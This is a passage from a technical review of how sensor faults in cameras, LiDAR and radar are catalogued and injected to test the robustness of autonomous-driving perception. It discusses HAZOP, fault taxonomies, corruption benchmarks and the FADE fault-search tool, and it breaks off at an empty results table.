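| Intermittent | She appears, vanishes and reappears | The link keeps losing packets | No |

The faults in the last four rows can occur while every part of the camera is working, so an analyst who goes through the camera's parts has no particular reason to think of them. But one who has to consider the word "late" will probably think of delayed frames.

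"Late" and "intermittent" both describe the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which Molloy and McDermid use as an example. The Uber test car identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before it hit her. Before that, it repeatedly changed its classification of her, each time discarding its record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would continue along the turning lanes instead of crossing the road.

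The loss of memory in this example could happen with a working sensor, but a loose connector that made the image flicker might also have caused it. A fault that removes every fifth frame could therefore do much more harm than losing a fifth of the data suggests, which is a good reason to give intermittent faults their own entries.

The method also produces many deviations that aren't sensor faults. One of the paper's illustrations of "no" shows pedestrians hidden behind trees and behind each other, but a camera with no fault would deliver the same image. Someone has to separate these cases from the sensor faults after the analysis.

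A bigger weakness for a catalogue is that HAZOP gives little detail about mechanisms. In their worked tables for a lane-keeping camera, Molloy and McDermid examine six quantities, such as the position of the lane markings, and record 26 deviations, considering each on three types of road. But the column of causes repeats a few general phrases, including "Malfunctioning Camera unit" and "Incorrect interpretation of Camera data". Testers cannot test for a malfunctioning camera unit until an FMEA or a similar analysis has broken the phrase down into specific faults, such as cracked lenses and dead pixels.

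The tables also depend heavily on the people who fill them in. The guideword "late" doesn't appear in those for lane-keeping or adaptive cruise control, although an old lane position would matter. In the table for emergency braking, a radar that overstates the distance to the car ahead makes the brakes come on too early, when it should surely make them come on too late. The cruise-control table lists the car getting too close as an effect of the same error. Slips like this are easy to make in a long table, and having a second reader check the entries independently is an easy way to catch them.

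Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway. They reply that the malfunctions are turning up in cars on the road, such as a Tesla that misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light. This is a fair argument for some systematic analysis, but it doesn't show that their guidewords would have caught the malfunctions beforehand, because they added "intermittent" after studying past malfunctions. When they wrote, they were only beginning to try the method on a small delivery robot.

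They also acknowledge that the number of combinations could grow too large to handle, that they analysed one type of sensor at a time, and that failures with a common cause were beyond the paper's scope. To keep the work manageable, they suggest following civil aviation, where aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design is new. The Airbus A380, for example, has steerable landing gear, so its wheels might not be aligned with the direction of travel at touchdown, and engineers could add that hazard to the usual list. A shared list of camera faults could work the same way, with each manufacturer adding the faults of its own hardware.

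### A taxonomy across cameras, LiDAR and radar

Possenti and colleagues reviewed the literature on all three sensors and sorted the faults into five categories by root cause. The table shows how the 94 routines in their fault-injection toolkit divide among these categories.

| Origin | Examples | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, ageing laser, weak radar amplifier | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
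| Environment | Fog, mud, glare, radar echoes from buildings | 13 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Calibration | Shifted mounting, wrong focus, wrong colour balance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Software | Lost packets, wrong timestamps, failed noise reduction | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Compound | Cracked lens with condensation, scanner fault in fog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 | 94 |

The calibration and software rows cover most of what the five-component camera list omits. "Software" here means only the code inside the sensor or supplied with it, so neural network errors are excluded, which suits a catalogue of input faults. The taxonomy leaves out other sensors, such as ultrasonic ones.

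The 94 routines do not correspond to 94 distinct faults. Electrical overload has separate routines for partial and total loss, while one LiDAR routine imitates rain, fog and other airborne scatter.

The table also does not measure how fragile each sensor is. It lists 15 hardware routines for the camera and three for the radar. One possible reason is that a radar without moving parts is mechanically simpler. Another is that researchers have written much less about radar hardware faults, and two of the three radar entries come from a model of an airborne radar. Possenti and colleagues mention both reasons, but counting published faults cannot separate their effects.

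The boundaries between root-cause categories can be unintuitive. Water inside a housing is an environmental fault, for example, while the worn seal that lets moisture into a LiDAR is a hardware fault. A loose mounting appears under environment if the sensor wobbles, and under calibration if vibration has shifted its position relative to the other sensors. Timing errors between sensors count as software faults because they arise in the firmware, though their effect resembles a misalignment. Possenti and colleagues accept that one phenomenon can appear in two categories if it acts through different mechanisms. This overlap is harmless in a catalogue unless someone adds up the categories as though they were separate.

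The compound faults have the weakest support. The taxonomy lists six kinds, including a misaligned sensor in fog and a radar deformed by heat near reflective surfaces. Possenti and colleagues derived them by combining single faults from the other four categories. The combinations are plausible, but they are not a record of faults engineers have seen in damaged vehicles. The toolkit also has only three compound routines for the camera, although the 38 single-fault camera routines could form 703 pairs.

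### Severity levels and time patterns in the toolkit

Faults that vary in strength come in four levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. A fault that is either present or absent, such as a crashed driver, has no level.

For a few faults, a physical formula determines how the effect grows. The LiDAR fog routine multiplies the strength of each returning pulse by

e^(−2βr)

where r is the distance to the object and β is larger in thicker fog. The 2 is there because the light passes through the fog twice. The routine also deletes every point beyond the visibility V = 3.912/β, the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. With a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.039 per metre. A pulse from an object 10 metres away keeps 46% of its strength, and one from 50 metres away keeps 2%.

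With a formula like this, an engineer can replace the word "severe" with a visibility in metres and compare it with weather records. However, Possenti and colleagues warn that they use the formula only to set severity and do not claim that it predicts a LiDAR's real range in fog. Similar formulas describe how rain and failed antenna elements affect the radar. If half the elements fail, the signal loses about 6 decibels.

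The designers set the other levels heuristically, simply making each one stronger than the last. A "severe" crack is therefore not necessarily comparable to a "severe" fog, and any claim of robustness "up to severe" should give the underlying parameters.

The toolkit's time patterns are more elaborate than those in most lists. It applies faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. A crack keeps the same shape throughout a burst, while a transient disturbance gets a new random pattern in every frame. Some compound faults combine the two, such as a fixed crack with changing condensation. Faults that develop slowly, such as laser ageing, can worsen in steps from mild to extreme.

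That last option compresses a long process into a single recording. This is adequate for finding the level at which a detector fails, but less suitable for testing a monitor that compares current data with data from a minute ago. Such a monitor might detect a laser's ageing when it happens within minutes but miss the same ageing spread over two years.

Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that their routines reproduce the visible symptoms of a fault in finished images, point clouds and radar scans, and do not simulate the light or radio waves that produce these data. They describe the routines for water inside the housing, corrosion and failed antenna elements as functional stand-ins. Their published examples show one frame per sensor, and they have not yet compared the imitated weather with real recordings of rain and snow. Because the severity levels are also uncalibrated, they say that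 users should treat results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. A detector that fails at "moderate" blur has a weakness worth investigating, but nobody yet knows how many cars on the road have blur that bad.

### Two surveys of sensor failures

Two literature surveys cover similar material but don't provide a toolkit. According to the summary by Possenti and colleagues, *A survey on sensor failures in autonomous vehicles* (Matos and colleagues, 2024) covers ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning and inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation) as well as cameras, LiDAR and radar. It also discusses remedies, such as combining sensors, adding spare ones and recalibrating.

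*From modality performance to graceful degradation* (Viktor, 2026) is a survey that follows PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. It links how a sensor works to the ways it degrades and the consequences for the vehicle. It separates sensor degradation, sensor failure and perception failure. A LiDAR with a weak laser would count as sensor degradation, a dead LiDAR as sensor failure, and a detector that misses a clearly visible cyclist as perception failure. Only the first two belong in a catalogue of input faults.

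For a vehicle that relies heavily on satellite positioning, Matos and colleagues are the better starting point, because the other two works leave that sensor out. Viktor's chain is more useful for deciding which faults matter, because it extends to the car's behaviour. Viktor also proposes keeping a sensor's health separate from the system's confidence in its task, which is sensible because a detector can report high confidence on a frozen image.

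Comparing earlier work, Possenti and colleagues rate both surveys as only partly covering the sensors' internal components and their software and calibration faults. They rate Viktor as partly covering compound faults and Matos and colleagues as not covering them at all. They are arguing for a new taxonomy, and they rate their own work as fully covering every category. Their observation about compound faults still seems reasonable, because a survey organised by sensor will tend to miss faults that involve two sensors.

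A systematic search is also limited to what researchers have published, whatever protocol it follows. If a manufacturer discovers an unusual radar fault in its own workshop and does not disclose it, the fault will not appear in any survey.

### Sorting by origin or by symptom

When testing a neural network, it makes sense to group faults that change its input data in the same way, as Ceccarelli and Secci did when they merged dust on the image sensor with dirt on the lens. Grouping shortens the test list and does not weaken a worst-case certificate, provided that the severity range covers the worst of the merged causes.

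The causes matter when someone needs to know how often a fault occurs, how long it lasts, or what else happens at the same time. Blur, for example, can come from four of the five origins. The first three causes in the table are in the taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues, and failed sharpening is on the camera list. The last two columns are reasoned guesses, not measurements.

| Cause of the blur | Origin | Likely time pattern | Other sensors likely to suffer |
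|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vibration reduction | Hardware | Until repaired, worst on rough roads | None |
| Condensation | Environment | Until the lens clears | LiDAR and radar |
| Drifting focus | Calibration | Grows slowly | None |
| Failed sharpening | Software | Until someone restarts or updates the camera | Cameras with the same software |

A system that relies on LiDAR when its camera is blurred could cope well with drifting focus but badly with condensation, which can also affect the LiDAR. A single entry called "blur, all other sensors healthy" would not distinguish between the two faults.

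Testers who assume that sensor faults are independent can greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose that dirty patches appear on the camera image during 2% of driving time, half of it because of mud and half because of dust on the image sensor. The LiDAR is dirty only when there is mud on the camera, and then only half the time, so it is dirty during 0.5% of driving time. A tester who knows only these two totals and assumes independence will expect both sensors to be dirty during 2% × 0.5% = 0.01% of driving time. The true figure is 0.5%, 50 times as high.

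Knowing a fault's origin also helps in choosing a monitor for it. Possenti and colleagues suggest comparing sensors with one another to find calibration faults, and checking timestamps and frame sequences to find software faults. A timestamp check can detect a late frame even if the image looks normal, but it can't detect mud on the lens.

Sorting faults by origin has its own problem, because one cause can have many symptoms. For heat, salt water and electrical overload, Ceccarelli and Secci refer the reader to the effects of all the other failures. Nobody could test an entry called "heat" without first deciding whether it meant noise, blur or no image.

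The practical solution is to record both the causes and the transformations. Each cause gets its own catalogue entry, which gives its frequency, its time pattern and the faults it may occur with, and several entries can refer to the same transformation. The laboratory then runs the blur test once, up to the highest severity that any of the four causes requires, and runs further tests for the combinations. This makes the catalogue longer but does not necessarily add single-fault tests.

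### How later lists inherit from earlier ones

The published lists agree a good deal, but some draw on earlier ones. Ceccarelli and Secci published a first version of their camera analysis in 2020. The developers of FADE, a tool for testing self-driving software, built on it, and Possenti and colleagues then drew on both. When their taxonomy cites the two earlier works for a broken lens, for example, much of the support may come from a single analysis.

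The 2026 taxonomy also reuses earlier names for camera hardware faults, including banding, bright lines, dead pixels, "No Action", "No Bayer Filter" and broken vibration reduction. For LiDAR hardware, it relies mainly on a single 2023 study of failure modes by Chang and colleagues.

Reusing an earlier fault list saves each team from having to rediscover faults such as condensation, but the qualifications attached to a fault can be lost. The original analysts thought bright lines were too rare to simulate, yet the new taxonomy lists them beside dead pixels without indicating how common either is. Reuse can also repeat omissions. If the first list had left out dust on the image sensor, later researchers who started from it might not have looked for it.

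Ceccarelli and Secci added a literature review to their FMEA to avoid missing relevant failures, and cross-checked the result against research on deliberately altered images and on varied training images. These steps probably improved the list, but they could still add only faults that other researchers had already imagined or met. Even ordinary faults can be missed for a while. The 2020 version of their software couldn't simulate flare, which is familiar to anyone who has driven toward a low sun.

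Agreement between lists would be much stronger evidence if the analysts had worked separately. Two teams could examine the same camera without consulting the published lists, and the faults that only one team found would give some idea of how many both had missed. Statistical methods can estimate that number from the overlap between the teams' lists, but they need to allow for the teams' similar training and habits. The lists discussed here cannot support such an estimate because the analysts had read one another's work.

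## Experiments that inject faults into learned systems

Ceccarelli and Secci could not rank their camera failures by risk, but they could inject faults to measure the harm. In such an experiment, the experimenter applies a fault to data from a healthy sensor and runs the learned system on both the original and the faulty data. The difference between the results is the harm the fault does to that particular system.

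### Camera failures applied to six car detectors

Ceccarelli and Secci turned the 15 failures in their software into 130 configurations. For example, blur has 25 strengths, dirt has 36 overlay pictures, and missing demosaicing has a single version. They applied every configuration to street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested six car-detection neural networks on the results. Four use one camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use a pair of cameras and also locate each car in three dimensions. In the two-camera tests, they applied failures to only one camera.

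The score was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. The table gives the rounded AP of the four single-camera detectors.

| Configuration | FastBox | SqueezeDet | SqueezeDet+ | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy images | 87 | 86 | 89 | 88 |
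| Dirt, worst of 36 pictures | 78 | 74 | 78 | 78 |
| Scratched lens, worst of 16 pictures | 68 | 69 | 72 | 60 |
| Rain on the lens, worst of 5 pictures | 38 | 33 | 41 | 21 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, strong and blurred | 1 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| No Bayer filter | under 10 | under 10 | under 10 | under 10 |
| No demosaicing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Banding and dead pixels did the least damage. The largest loss from either was 4 points, when ResNet50 fell from 88% to 84%. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because a fault can also raise a score by a similar amount. When Ceccarelli and Secci drew a black line down the middle of one camera's images, Disp R-CNN's three-dimensional score rose by 5 points, from 58% to 63%.

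The zeros for missing demosaicing also need careful interpretation. The injection routine splits each pixel into its colour parts, which doubles the height and width of the image, and Ceccarelli and Secci attribute some detectors' problems to this unexpected size. DSGN crashed on these images. Disp R-CNN processed them and scored 89% for finding cars in the picture, almost as much as on healthy images. A real camera with the same failure might produce a picture of the normal size, so a catalogue entry should give the dimensions of the faulty image as well as its colours.

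The results for colour fringes are harder to dismiss. A lens bends red and blue light by slightly different amounts, and objects get coloured edges if the image processor doesn't correct for this. Even weak fringes without blur lowered ResNet50's score by 31 points and FastBox's by 64. With the same weak fringes in one camera, DSGN still scored 58% for finding cars in the picture, but its score for placing them in three dimensions fell from 71% to 1%. A two-camera system works out distance by matching the two pictures, and the fringes probably spoil the match. The entry's pass criterion should therefore cover three-dimensional placement as well as detection in the picture, because the loss in placement matters most for braking.

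Failures of the image processor should therefore have their own entries, even though most of the camera list concerns the lens. Dead pixels need at least a quick test. Ceccarelli and Secci scattered dead pixels at random and point out that a few altered pixels in well-chosen positions can make a classifier fail.

### The same failures in a simulated car

Ceccarelli and Secci also injected 17 of the configurations into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The driving agent, a trained network, received one small front-camera image at each step and chose five points for the car to follow. They ran each configuration 150 times, spread over straight roads, single turns and longer routes. Another 150 runs with a fault-free camera brought the total to 2,700, or about 80 hours of simulated driving.

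The agent had 4 collisions with the healthy camera, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. The worst five configurations were a black image, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens, none of which is among the bottom three failures in the table. The detectors, however, had tolerated most scratched lenses, with ResNet50 averaging 82% over the 16 pictures. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of picture, since the simulated car was tested with only one of the 16. But the ranking clearly depends on the system, and Ceccarelli and Secci conclude that no single ranking of camera failures is possible. A supplier therefore can't use a published ranking to shorten a catalogue.

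The agent's training included blurred and noisy images, yet blur and noise were among the five worst faults. So a fault shouldn't be removed from the catalogue just because the developers trained the network on something similar.

Some runs with a completely black image succeeded because the car drove straight ahead and nothing was in its way. Most collisions in the experiment occurred during turns, so a test on empty straight roads would have missed them. The pass criterion therefore needs to include the manoeuvre.

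### Benchmarks with a fixed list of corruptions

Researchers who want to compare models need to give them all the same faults. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, established the format for such tests. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, kept the five levels but considered many of the existing corruptions unrealistic for driving. They designed 27 of their own for cameras and LiDAR: four for weather, ten for the sensors, three for motion, eight for the objects in the scene and two for alignment between sensors.

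Some of the 27 corruptions do not belong in a catalogue of sensor faults. Three of the object corruptions stretch, shear or rotate the cars in the data, but a working camera would accurately record a car with an unusual shape. The two alignment corruptions could be added to a catalogue unchanged. One disturbs the stored positions of the sensors, and the other gives the detector the previous frame from one sensor with the current frame from the other. Dong and colleagues mention that one driving dataset needed recalibration almost every day during its collection, a rare indication of how often a fault occurs.

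In tests of 24 detectors, motion corruptions did the most damage. One of these imitates errors in motion compensation. A LiDAR takes time to complete a scan, so software uses the car's estimated movement to put all the points into one coordinate frame. If the estimate is wrong, the point cloud is distorted even though the LiDAR works perfectly. An analyst who examines only the LiDAR's parts could easily miss this fault, and the damage done by motion corruptions is a good reason to add it to the catalogue. Detectors that combined LiDAR and cameras withstood corruption better than the others, while those with cameras alone were extremely vulnerable.

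Fixed fault lists stay in use for years. *Robo3D* (2023) has eight LiDAR corruptions, and *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) still uses all eight. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) scores its detector on the 27 corruptions from Dong and colleagues. Reusing a list makes results easier to compare over time, but faults missing from the list remain untested. Comparisons are still limited, and *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats scores from other papers only as context because the corruption recipes, severity levels and scoring software differ.

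Some newer fault lists contain details that a catalogue needs. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) specifies which sensor faults occur together, which many benchmarks leave out. Fog disturbs both the camera and the LiDAR, while night affects only the camera. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) lists eight camera and five LiDAR faults, and distinguishes those that affect the whole frame from local ones such as mud. It also cautions that the list should not be read as a complete model of real sensor failures.

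*DRIVE-C* (2026) covers only a front camera, in ten scenarios from two recording sessions. Its most useful result for a catalogue is that the network supplied with the dataset to judge the camera's health had limited sensitivity to sensor noise, compression artefacts and poor focus. Anyone writing a catalogue entry that relies on a monitor to catch slight blur should first test whether it does.

### How an average hides the worst fault

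Benchmarks usually condense their results into one number. Dong and colleagues calculate

AP_cor = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP_c,s

where C is the set of corruption types, |C| is how many there are, and AP_c,s is the average precision under corruption c at severity s. The formula averages over the five severities of each corruption and then over the corruptions.

Suppose detector A scores 80% on 26 of the 27 corruptions and 0% on the last, at every severity, while detector B scores 75% on all 27. A ranks higher by average score, with 77% to B's 75%. But a worst-case certificate with a 70% pass threshold requires that score on every corruption, so B passes and A fails.

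An average can also hide variation within a single fault class. In Ceccarelli and Secci's experiment, ResNet50 averaged 67% over the five pictures of rain on the lens, but scored 21% with one of them. An average over all 130 configurations would also depend on how many variants each failure has. Dirt and scratched lenses together account for 52 configurations, so these two failures would get 40% of the weight even though the detectors mostly tolerated them, while missing demosaicing would get less than 1%.

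An average also depends on which tests apply. Dong and colleagues don't run camera noise on detectors that use only LiDAR, so they caution that averages for different kinds of detector are not directly comparable. A certificate can avoid this problem by reporting the lowest AP_c,s together with the fault and severity that produced it. Anyone with the full table of results can do this without running another test.

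### From recorded data to a moving car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked whether results on recorded data predict what happens on the road. They collected 72 ways of disturbing sensor data, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR. They first applied these to recordings, then replayed the recordings on the test car's computers to see which disturbances could run fast enough. Finally, they disturbed the live data while the car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove along a public street with a 30 km/h limit.

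Tests on the recordings predicted driving behaviour poorly. Some disturbances that looked mild offline made the car leave its lane or hit something, while others that badly affected the offline scores had little visible effect on the driving. The camera system, a network that turns images directly into steering commands, could steer unstably even when its average error was low.

A likely reason is that the network's steering affects the next image on the road but not in a recording. On the road, a small steering error moves the car, so the next image shows the street from a slightly wrong position, and the errors can build up. A developer can use recordings to find faults that need a catalogue entry, but a good score on recordings is weak evidence that a fault can be left out.

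The study has limits as a source for a fault catalogue. Its LiDAR system found objects by geometric clustering, without a trained network, so half of the results apply only indirectly to learned systems. Detailed physical models of weather ran too slowly for the live tests, so Lambertenghi and colleagues used approximations in which a LiDAR point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd), where α is larger in worse weather. Some of the 72 disturbances, such as zigzag patterns drawn over the image, do not correspond to any obvious sensor fault.

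### Whether robustness carries over to unlisted faults

Developers can often raise a benchmark score by training on distorted data. Since every catalogue omits some faults, it matters whether the improvement extends to those faults too.

Two older studies of image classifiers were discouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared many models on artificial corruptions and on photographs that differed naturally from the training data, and found that robustness to the first carried over poorly to the second. *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun et al., 2021) introduced artificial corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did worse on the new corruptions. The methods helped mainly when the distortions used in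 training resembled those in the test.

Hendrycks and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) that whether a method helps depends on the type of change. Training on artificial distortions helped with real blurred photographs, but no method helped with every natural change they tried. This fits the similarity explanation reasonably well, since artificial blur looks much like real blur.

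The evidence from driving and robotics is also mixed. Dong and colleagues tried several ways of varying the training data and gained little robustness. Lambertenghi and colleagues had better results from training their steering network further on disturbed images. The network then coped better with rain, glare and sensor artefacts, and drove as well as before in normal conditions. However, they trained and tested it on the same 450-metre street, so the improvement may not extend to other roads.

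Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, trained the vision part of a robot's network to withstand a printed-looking patch designed to mislead it. This recovered 44% of the success lost to the patch on one task. The same training brought no statistically significant benefit against a different attack, which altered selected images individually. Attacks are not sensor faults, and a network might generalise better from mud to dust than from one attack to another. Still, a developer who trains on every entry in the catalogue should keep a few fault classes out of training and test on those separately, because good results on the catalogue may otherwise reflect only what the network learned about those particular faults.

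### Blank frames and frozen frames

Jiang also measured how much the effect of a camera's data stopping depends on what the camera delivers instead. In one of his simulated tasks, a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin. The robot's network produces a new plan every second control step. Each plan covers several steps ahead, so seven or eight plans usually overlap, and the robot carries out a weighted average of them.

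With a working camera, the robot succeeded every time. Jiang then blanked the images for two of every seven queries, imitating a driver (the software that reads the camera) that fills the frame with zeros when the camera takes too long to respond. This reduced the success rate to 0.51. When the camera instead froze for the whole interruption, the success rate fell by at most 0.08.

The can doesn't move by itself, so a plan based on a slightly old image is still nearly right. A plan based on a blank image can be badly wrong and skew the average. The success rate fell from 0.12 with three blank queries in seven to zero with four, so extending a severity range by one lost frame can take a system from occasional success to none.

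Frozen frames can still be dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, and a pedestrian can step off the kerb in that time. A system that rejects black images might handle blank frames, the more damaging fault, safely but miss frozen ones. Jiang tested blank frames on one task, at one query rate and only in simulation. His numbers won't apply to other robots, but the gap is large enough to justify separate entries for blank and frozen frames.

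The entry should record whether the driver sends zeros, the last frame or nothing, how long it waits before doing so, and whether it marks the data as invalid. A driver might repeat the last frame for a tenth of a second and then switch to zeros, in which case one loose cable causes both faults in turn. A driver update could change this behaviour and make the catalogue out of date, even if the camera and the network stay the same.

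Processing after the network also affects the success rate. When Jiang replaced the weighted average of the plans with their median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values, the success rate with two blank queries rose from 0.51 to 0.69. The test result therefore applies to the whole chain from driver to motor command.

Zeros cause a further problem for systems that receive measurements instead of images. A zero can also be a real position or speed, so the network may be unable to tell a missing reading from a real one. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as closing a drawer, and replaced missing observations with zeros. With half the observations missing, networks that kept a memory of earlier observations retained 65–80% of their best performance, compared with 10–30% for the baseline networks.

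The formula for missing data sets only the probability that an observation arrives. If each step is independent and half of the observations are lost, the gaps average two steps. A disconnected sensor can lose the same share of the data in one long gap, which would make a memory of the last few steps much less useful. A dropout entry that gives only a percentage does not specify how long the gaps are.

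### Sensor faults in a hydraulic system

Most of the experiments use cameras, but many industrial models work with a few dozen simple measurements. In *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025) studied models that use 17 sensors, including pressure, temperature and flow sensors, to assess the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator (a pressure store). The models receive the mean and variance of each signal over a period of time rather than the raw signal.

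This simplification determines which faults can do damage. If a fault adds a constant b to every reading, the mean rises by b and the variance stays the same:

μ′ = μ + b, σ²′ = σ²

If it adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the opposite happens, at least on average over a long signal:

μ′ = μ, σ²′ = σ² + τ²

The experimental results matched the algebra. Constant offsets quickly harmed models that used only means and had no effect on those that used only variances. Noise harmed the variance models almost immediately. When Adams and colleagues corrupted the sensors one at a time, starting with the least important, the accuracy of the mean models began to fall only once more than ten sensors were noisy. An engineer can therefore predict some results from the calculations that come before the model, and should revisit the catalogue if those calculations change.

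Adams and colleagues put the faults into the training data and kept the test data healthy, imitating a laboratory rig with bad sensors. This is the reverse of most tests for a certificate. The algebra holds either way, but the measured accuracies do not apply to a model that was trained on good data and whose sensor fails later. For that case, an engineer would have to repeat the experiment with the faults in the test data.

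They also report that a fault in a single sensor generally made no difference. That result is an average over all 17 sensors, so it could hide serious harm from a fault in one important sensor. A catalogue with an entry for each sensor needs the 17 separate results.

### From measured harm to risk

In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) tried to connect the harm a fault does with the chance that it matters. They studied dust trapped on the image sensor during manufacture, which leaves a dark spot in the picture. Camera makers have to decide how large a spot can be before they scrap the camera.

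Artificial spots placed directly on the objects that a detector had to find raised the share of missed objects by up to 12.8 percentage points. For cars, that would mean missing about 43% instead of about 30%. Dark spots scattered at random over 1% of the pixels raised the share of missed objects by at most 1.2 points. Spots up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference, even when they lay on the objects.

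A worst-case certificate needs the first result, because a spot could cover a pedestrian. A probabilistic certificate could use the second, but only if spots fall at random and someone knows how many cameras have them. Augustine and colleagues say that number has to come from the production line.

One missed pedestrian is enough for an accident, even if it is practically impossible, as they say, for spots to cover every object in a frame at once. They tested separate images, but a real speck stays in the same place for the life of the camera while traffic passes behind it. Over a year of driving, it will cover many objects, most only briefly. A test on video would show whether the detector recovers in time.

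Injection studies need separate evidence that their faults are realistic. Augustine and colleagues compared the brightness of an artificial spot with that of a real one and found no significant difference. Most injection studies offer less evidence than this, but the comparison used a single example, and a test with so little data would detect only large differences. Dong and colleagues checked their artificial weather against recordings made in bad weather and report that detectors performed consistently on both. They do not claim this for the other corruptions, and they accept that nobody can list every corruption that occurs on real roads.

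An injection experiment cannot measure the effect of a fault that its designers left out. The first version of Ceccarelli and Secci's software lacked flare, and when they added it, SqueezeDet+'s score fell from 89% to 57%.

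## Searching and sampling a fault space too large to test in full

Testing each listed fault on its own is manageable. Possenti and colleagues provide 85 single-fault routines with up to four severities each, so a given driving scene needs at most 340 tests. But faults can occur together, such as a cracked lens and a misaligned radar in fog, and testers cannot run every combination. They have to pick a small part of the fault space, and what they can claim from the results depends on how they pick it.

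### The number of combinations

There are 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 ways to choose two faults from 85, and 85 × 84 × 83 / 6 = 98,770 ways to choose three. If every fault had four severities, each pair would have 4 × 4 = 16 versions, and testing all the pairs would take 57,120 tests. The real number is somewhat lower because some faults have no severity levels. The toolkit's nine compound routines cover very few of these combinations.

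Running all 57,120 versions in 100 one-minute driving scenes each would take one simulator almost 11 years. If the second fault can start at any of ten moments after the first, it would take about 109 years. A large company could spread that work over 1,000 simulators and finish in six weeks, so testing all pairs is expensive but possible. Triples would take one simulator 1,200 years even if all three faults always started together.

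Some pairs of faults don't need testing because one fault makes the other irrelevant. For example, blur makes no difference to a camera that has stopped working. Removing these pairs shortens the list, but about two-thirds of all pairs affect two different sensors, and one sensor's fault rarely makes the other's irrelevant.

### A genetic search with paired runs

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes FADE, a program that searches for fault settings that make a self-driving car behave dangerously. The paper divides faults into sensor damage ("active" faults) and outside interference ("passive" faults). Of its 16 camera faults, seven are damage, such as a broken lens, and nine are interference, such as mist. Its eight LiDAR faults include four of each.

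Each fault is a formula with adjustable parameters. For rain on the lens, these include the number, length, angle and transparency of the streaks. For a LiDAR that has turned on its mounting, they are two angles. One complete set of values is an "instance" of the fault. For each fault, FADE works as follows:

1. It generates 100 driving scenes. The other road users must start within sensor range and share a stretch of road with the car, so that the car has something to react to.
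2. It runs each scene with healthy sensors and drops the scene if the car breaks a safety rule.
3. It creates four random instances of the fault and runs the scene again with each.
4. It scores each instance on two measures: how much closer in time the car came to a collision than the healthy car did, and how far its path departed from the healthy car's path.
5. It keeps the best four instances and makes new ones by swapping parameter values between them or changing one value at random.
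6. It repeats the last two steps until the best four have stayed the same for three generations.

When a search uses two measures, there may be no single best instance. Suppose one instance brings the car 2 seconds closer to a collision and shifts its path slightly, while another brings it 1 second closer and shifts its path a lot. The search can keep both, because neither has the larger effect on both measures. It would drop an instance that brought the car half a second closer and barely shifted its path.

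FADE mostly injects one fault at a time, because Tian and colleagues consider simultaneous faults rare. They make an exception for faults with a common cause, and combine those due to bumpy roads, sleet or strong light. This sensibly shortens the list of pairs to test, but it omits faults that coincide by chance, such as a cracked lens and fog.

### How pairing ties a violation to a fault

Tian and colleagues object that earlier camera experiments, including those of Ceccarelli and Secci, did not check whether the injected fault caused the violation. For example, the simulated car had one more collision when its camera had a dead pixel than when the camera was healthy, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

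FADE counts a violation only if the fault-free car has driven the same scene without a violation. The fault is then the only deliberate difference between the two runs, which makes it the most likely explanation. This isn't complete proof, because real-time driving software may behave slightly differently when a scene is repeated, so the fault-free car may have passed by luck. Tian and colleagues reduce this risk by attributing violations in a given scene to a fault only if more than five instances of the fault lead to one.

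Dropping every scene that the healthy car fails also makes FADE miss some faults. If the healthy car exceeds the speed limit in a scene, FADE will never find a fault that turns the speeding into a crash.

Tian and colleagues count collisions, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light, and failing to reach a destination that the healthy car reached as violations. A car that detects a broken LiDAR and stops safely at the roadside has therefore committed a violation, although many catalogues would treat that as a pass. They leave the seriousness of the violations to later work, so anyone using their counts for certification would first have to separate the crashes from the safe stops.

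### Results on Baidu Apollo

Tian and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines cameras with LiDAR. They repeated the whole search ten times. The table gives the average number of violations for faults that have a rough equivalent on both sensors. The counts appear to be scenes out of 100.

| Fault | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
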